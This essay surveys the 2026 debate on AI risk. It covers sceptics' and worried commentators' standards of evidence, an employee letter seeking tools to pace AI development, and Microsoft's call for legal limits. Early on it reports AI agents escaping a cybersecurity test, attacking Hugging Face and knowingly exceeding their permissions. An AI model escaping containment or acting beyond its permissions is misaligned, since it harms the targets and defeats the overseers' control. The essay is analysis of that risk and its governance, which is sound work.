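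In *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, Higgins (2026) complains that commentators panicked because they accepted the industry's story about how powerful its agents are. This is a fair criticism of people who repeated the early headlines. But Higgins also says the agents weren't really cheating or hacking, only following a logical path that OpenAI had failed to block. That is hard to reconcile with the transcripts, which show agents knowingly exceeding their permissions.

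### Whether sceptics move the bar

Worried people make the opposite complaint, that sceptics ask for an example and then reject every one they are given. Astral Codex Ten expected the July attack to end at least one argument, because people who wouldn't plan for an imminent event could now plan for one that had already happened.

The complaint that skeptics keep moving the bar is fair only if somebody said what would persuade them and then refused to accept it. Marcus asked how AI would cause extinction, and an attack on a software company doesn't answer that. The psychologist Steven Pinker was still arguing in the autumn that AI might not be so dangerous, and Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, called his public writing on the subject "dishonorable". But keeping an old opinion isn't moving the bar. To show that Pinker moved it, a critic would have to find an example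 that he once said would be convincing.

Some sceptical explanations would fit almost any incident. In the AI Now Institute's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, blames the July attack on the company's neglect of basic engineering. She thinks that attributing autonomy or intent to the models lets OpenAI avoid responsibility. OpenAI was responsible, but after any escape somebody can describe a barrier that would have prevented it, so a person who always stops at that explanation could never learn that models were becoming harder to contain. Sceptics could avoid this by saying in advance which precautions they consider adequate and agreeing that an escape from a test with those precautions would count against their view.

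### How positions moved after the summer

A week after OpenAI announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI development. They said companies may be close to automating AI research, while competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

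Stan (2026) counted signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. The total later reached 1,171 and included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the request, and contrasts this with the 2023 pause letter, which came from people outside the leading companies. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, objected on the same day that preaching doom and centralising control was more dangerous, although Meta AI's chief scientist had signed. Other critics suspected the leading companies of trying to change the rules in their favour.

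The signatures are useful evidence because the signatories see unreleased models and have careers that depend on AI's success. But they work with one another and read the same results, so their 1,171 signatures are much weaker evidence than 1,171 independent opinions would be. They asked for the means to slow down to be developed, which is a much smaller commitment than slowing down and so needs less evidence. Kapoor and Narayanan's worry about escalating controls would apply once governments had those means.

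In a passage Willison quoted in September, Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that the strongest reason to keep training much smarter models quickly is to build defences against other AI. But he also thought that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd" given the stakes.

By December, Microsoft was calling for legal limits. Its *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) states that "once-hypothetical risks are now concrete", citing the loss-of-control incidents and AI's discovery of critical software flaws. The company wants governments to test the most advanced models before release and to set limits on autonomous AI research that tighten as systems become more capable. It also wants legislators to decide in advance who would have the power to restrict other dangerous capabilities. Microsoft sells cloud computing and security services, so it might gain from some of these rules. Much of the rest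 of its plan aims at the kind of resilience Kapoor and Narayanan favour, through measures such as faster repair of software flaws and better screening of DNA orders.

Opinion is converging on AI self-improvement in a fully closed loop as a possible target for regulation. In a September post, Narayanan wrote that humans could lose control if this happened, and that the process would be a better target than computing power or amounts of harm. Narayanan also welcomed OpenAI's statement that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until it can be done safely. Those who agree on this target still disagree about how close such a loop is and whether it would produce superintelligence. Philosophical writers have also shifted the argument. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) considers how far a responsible sceptic can go and concludes that simply dismissing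 the prospect of superintelligence would be wrong.

### What each side says would change its mind

In a July lecture, published as *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan defended the normal-technology view "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as one caused by AI improving itself. He has not given a numerical threshold for a discontinuity. The doubled pace that METR estimated at Anthropic might count as one, or as a faster version of the old trend.

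Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) are more specific. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* announced a research organisation that will repeatedly test whether agents can carry out open-ended AI research. In the first results, expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers. If reviewers began to accept such papers regularly, that would be a clear warning by a standard the sceptics chose themselves.

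*Pacing the Frontier* does not say what finding would make its tools unnecessary, or what rate of progress should lead a government to use them. Casper predicts only what form a first attack would take. Forecasters have been the most specific, stating how much particular test results would raise or lower their estimates.

People worried about a runaway acceleration could adopt the same research test. If agents still failed at open-ended research after several more generations of models, that should make it seem less likely. Both sides would need to agree beforehand on how many generations to wait and who picks the reviewers.
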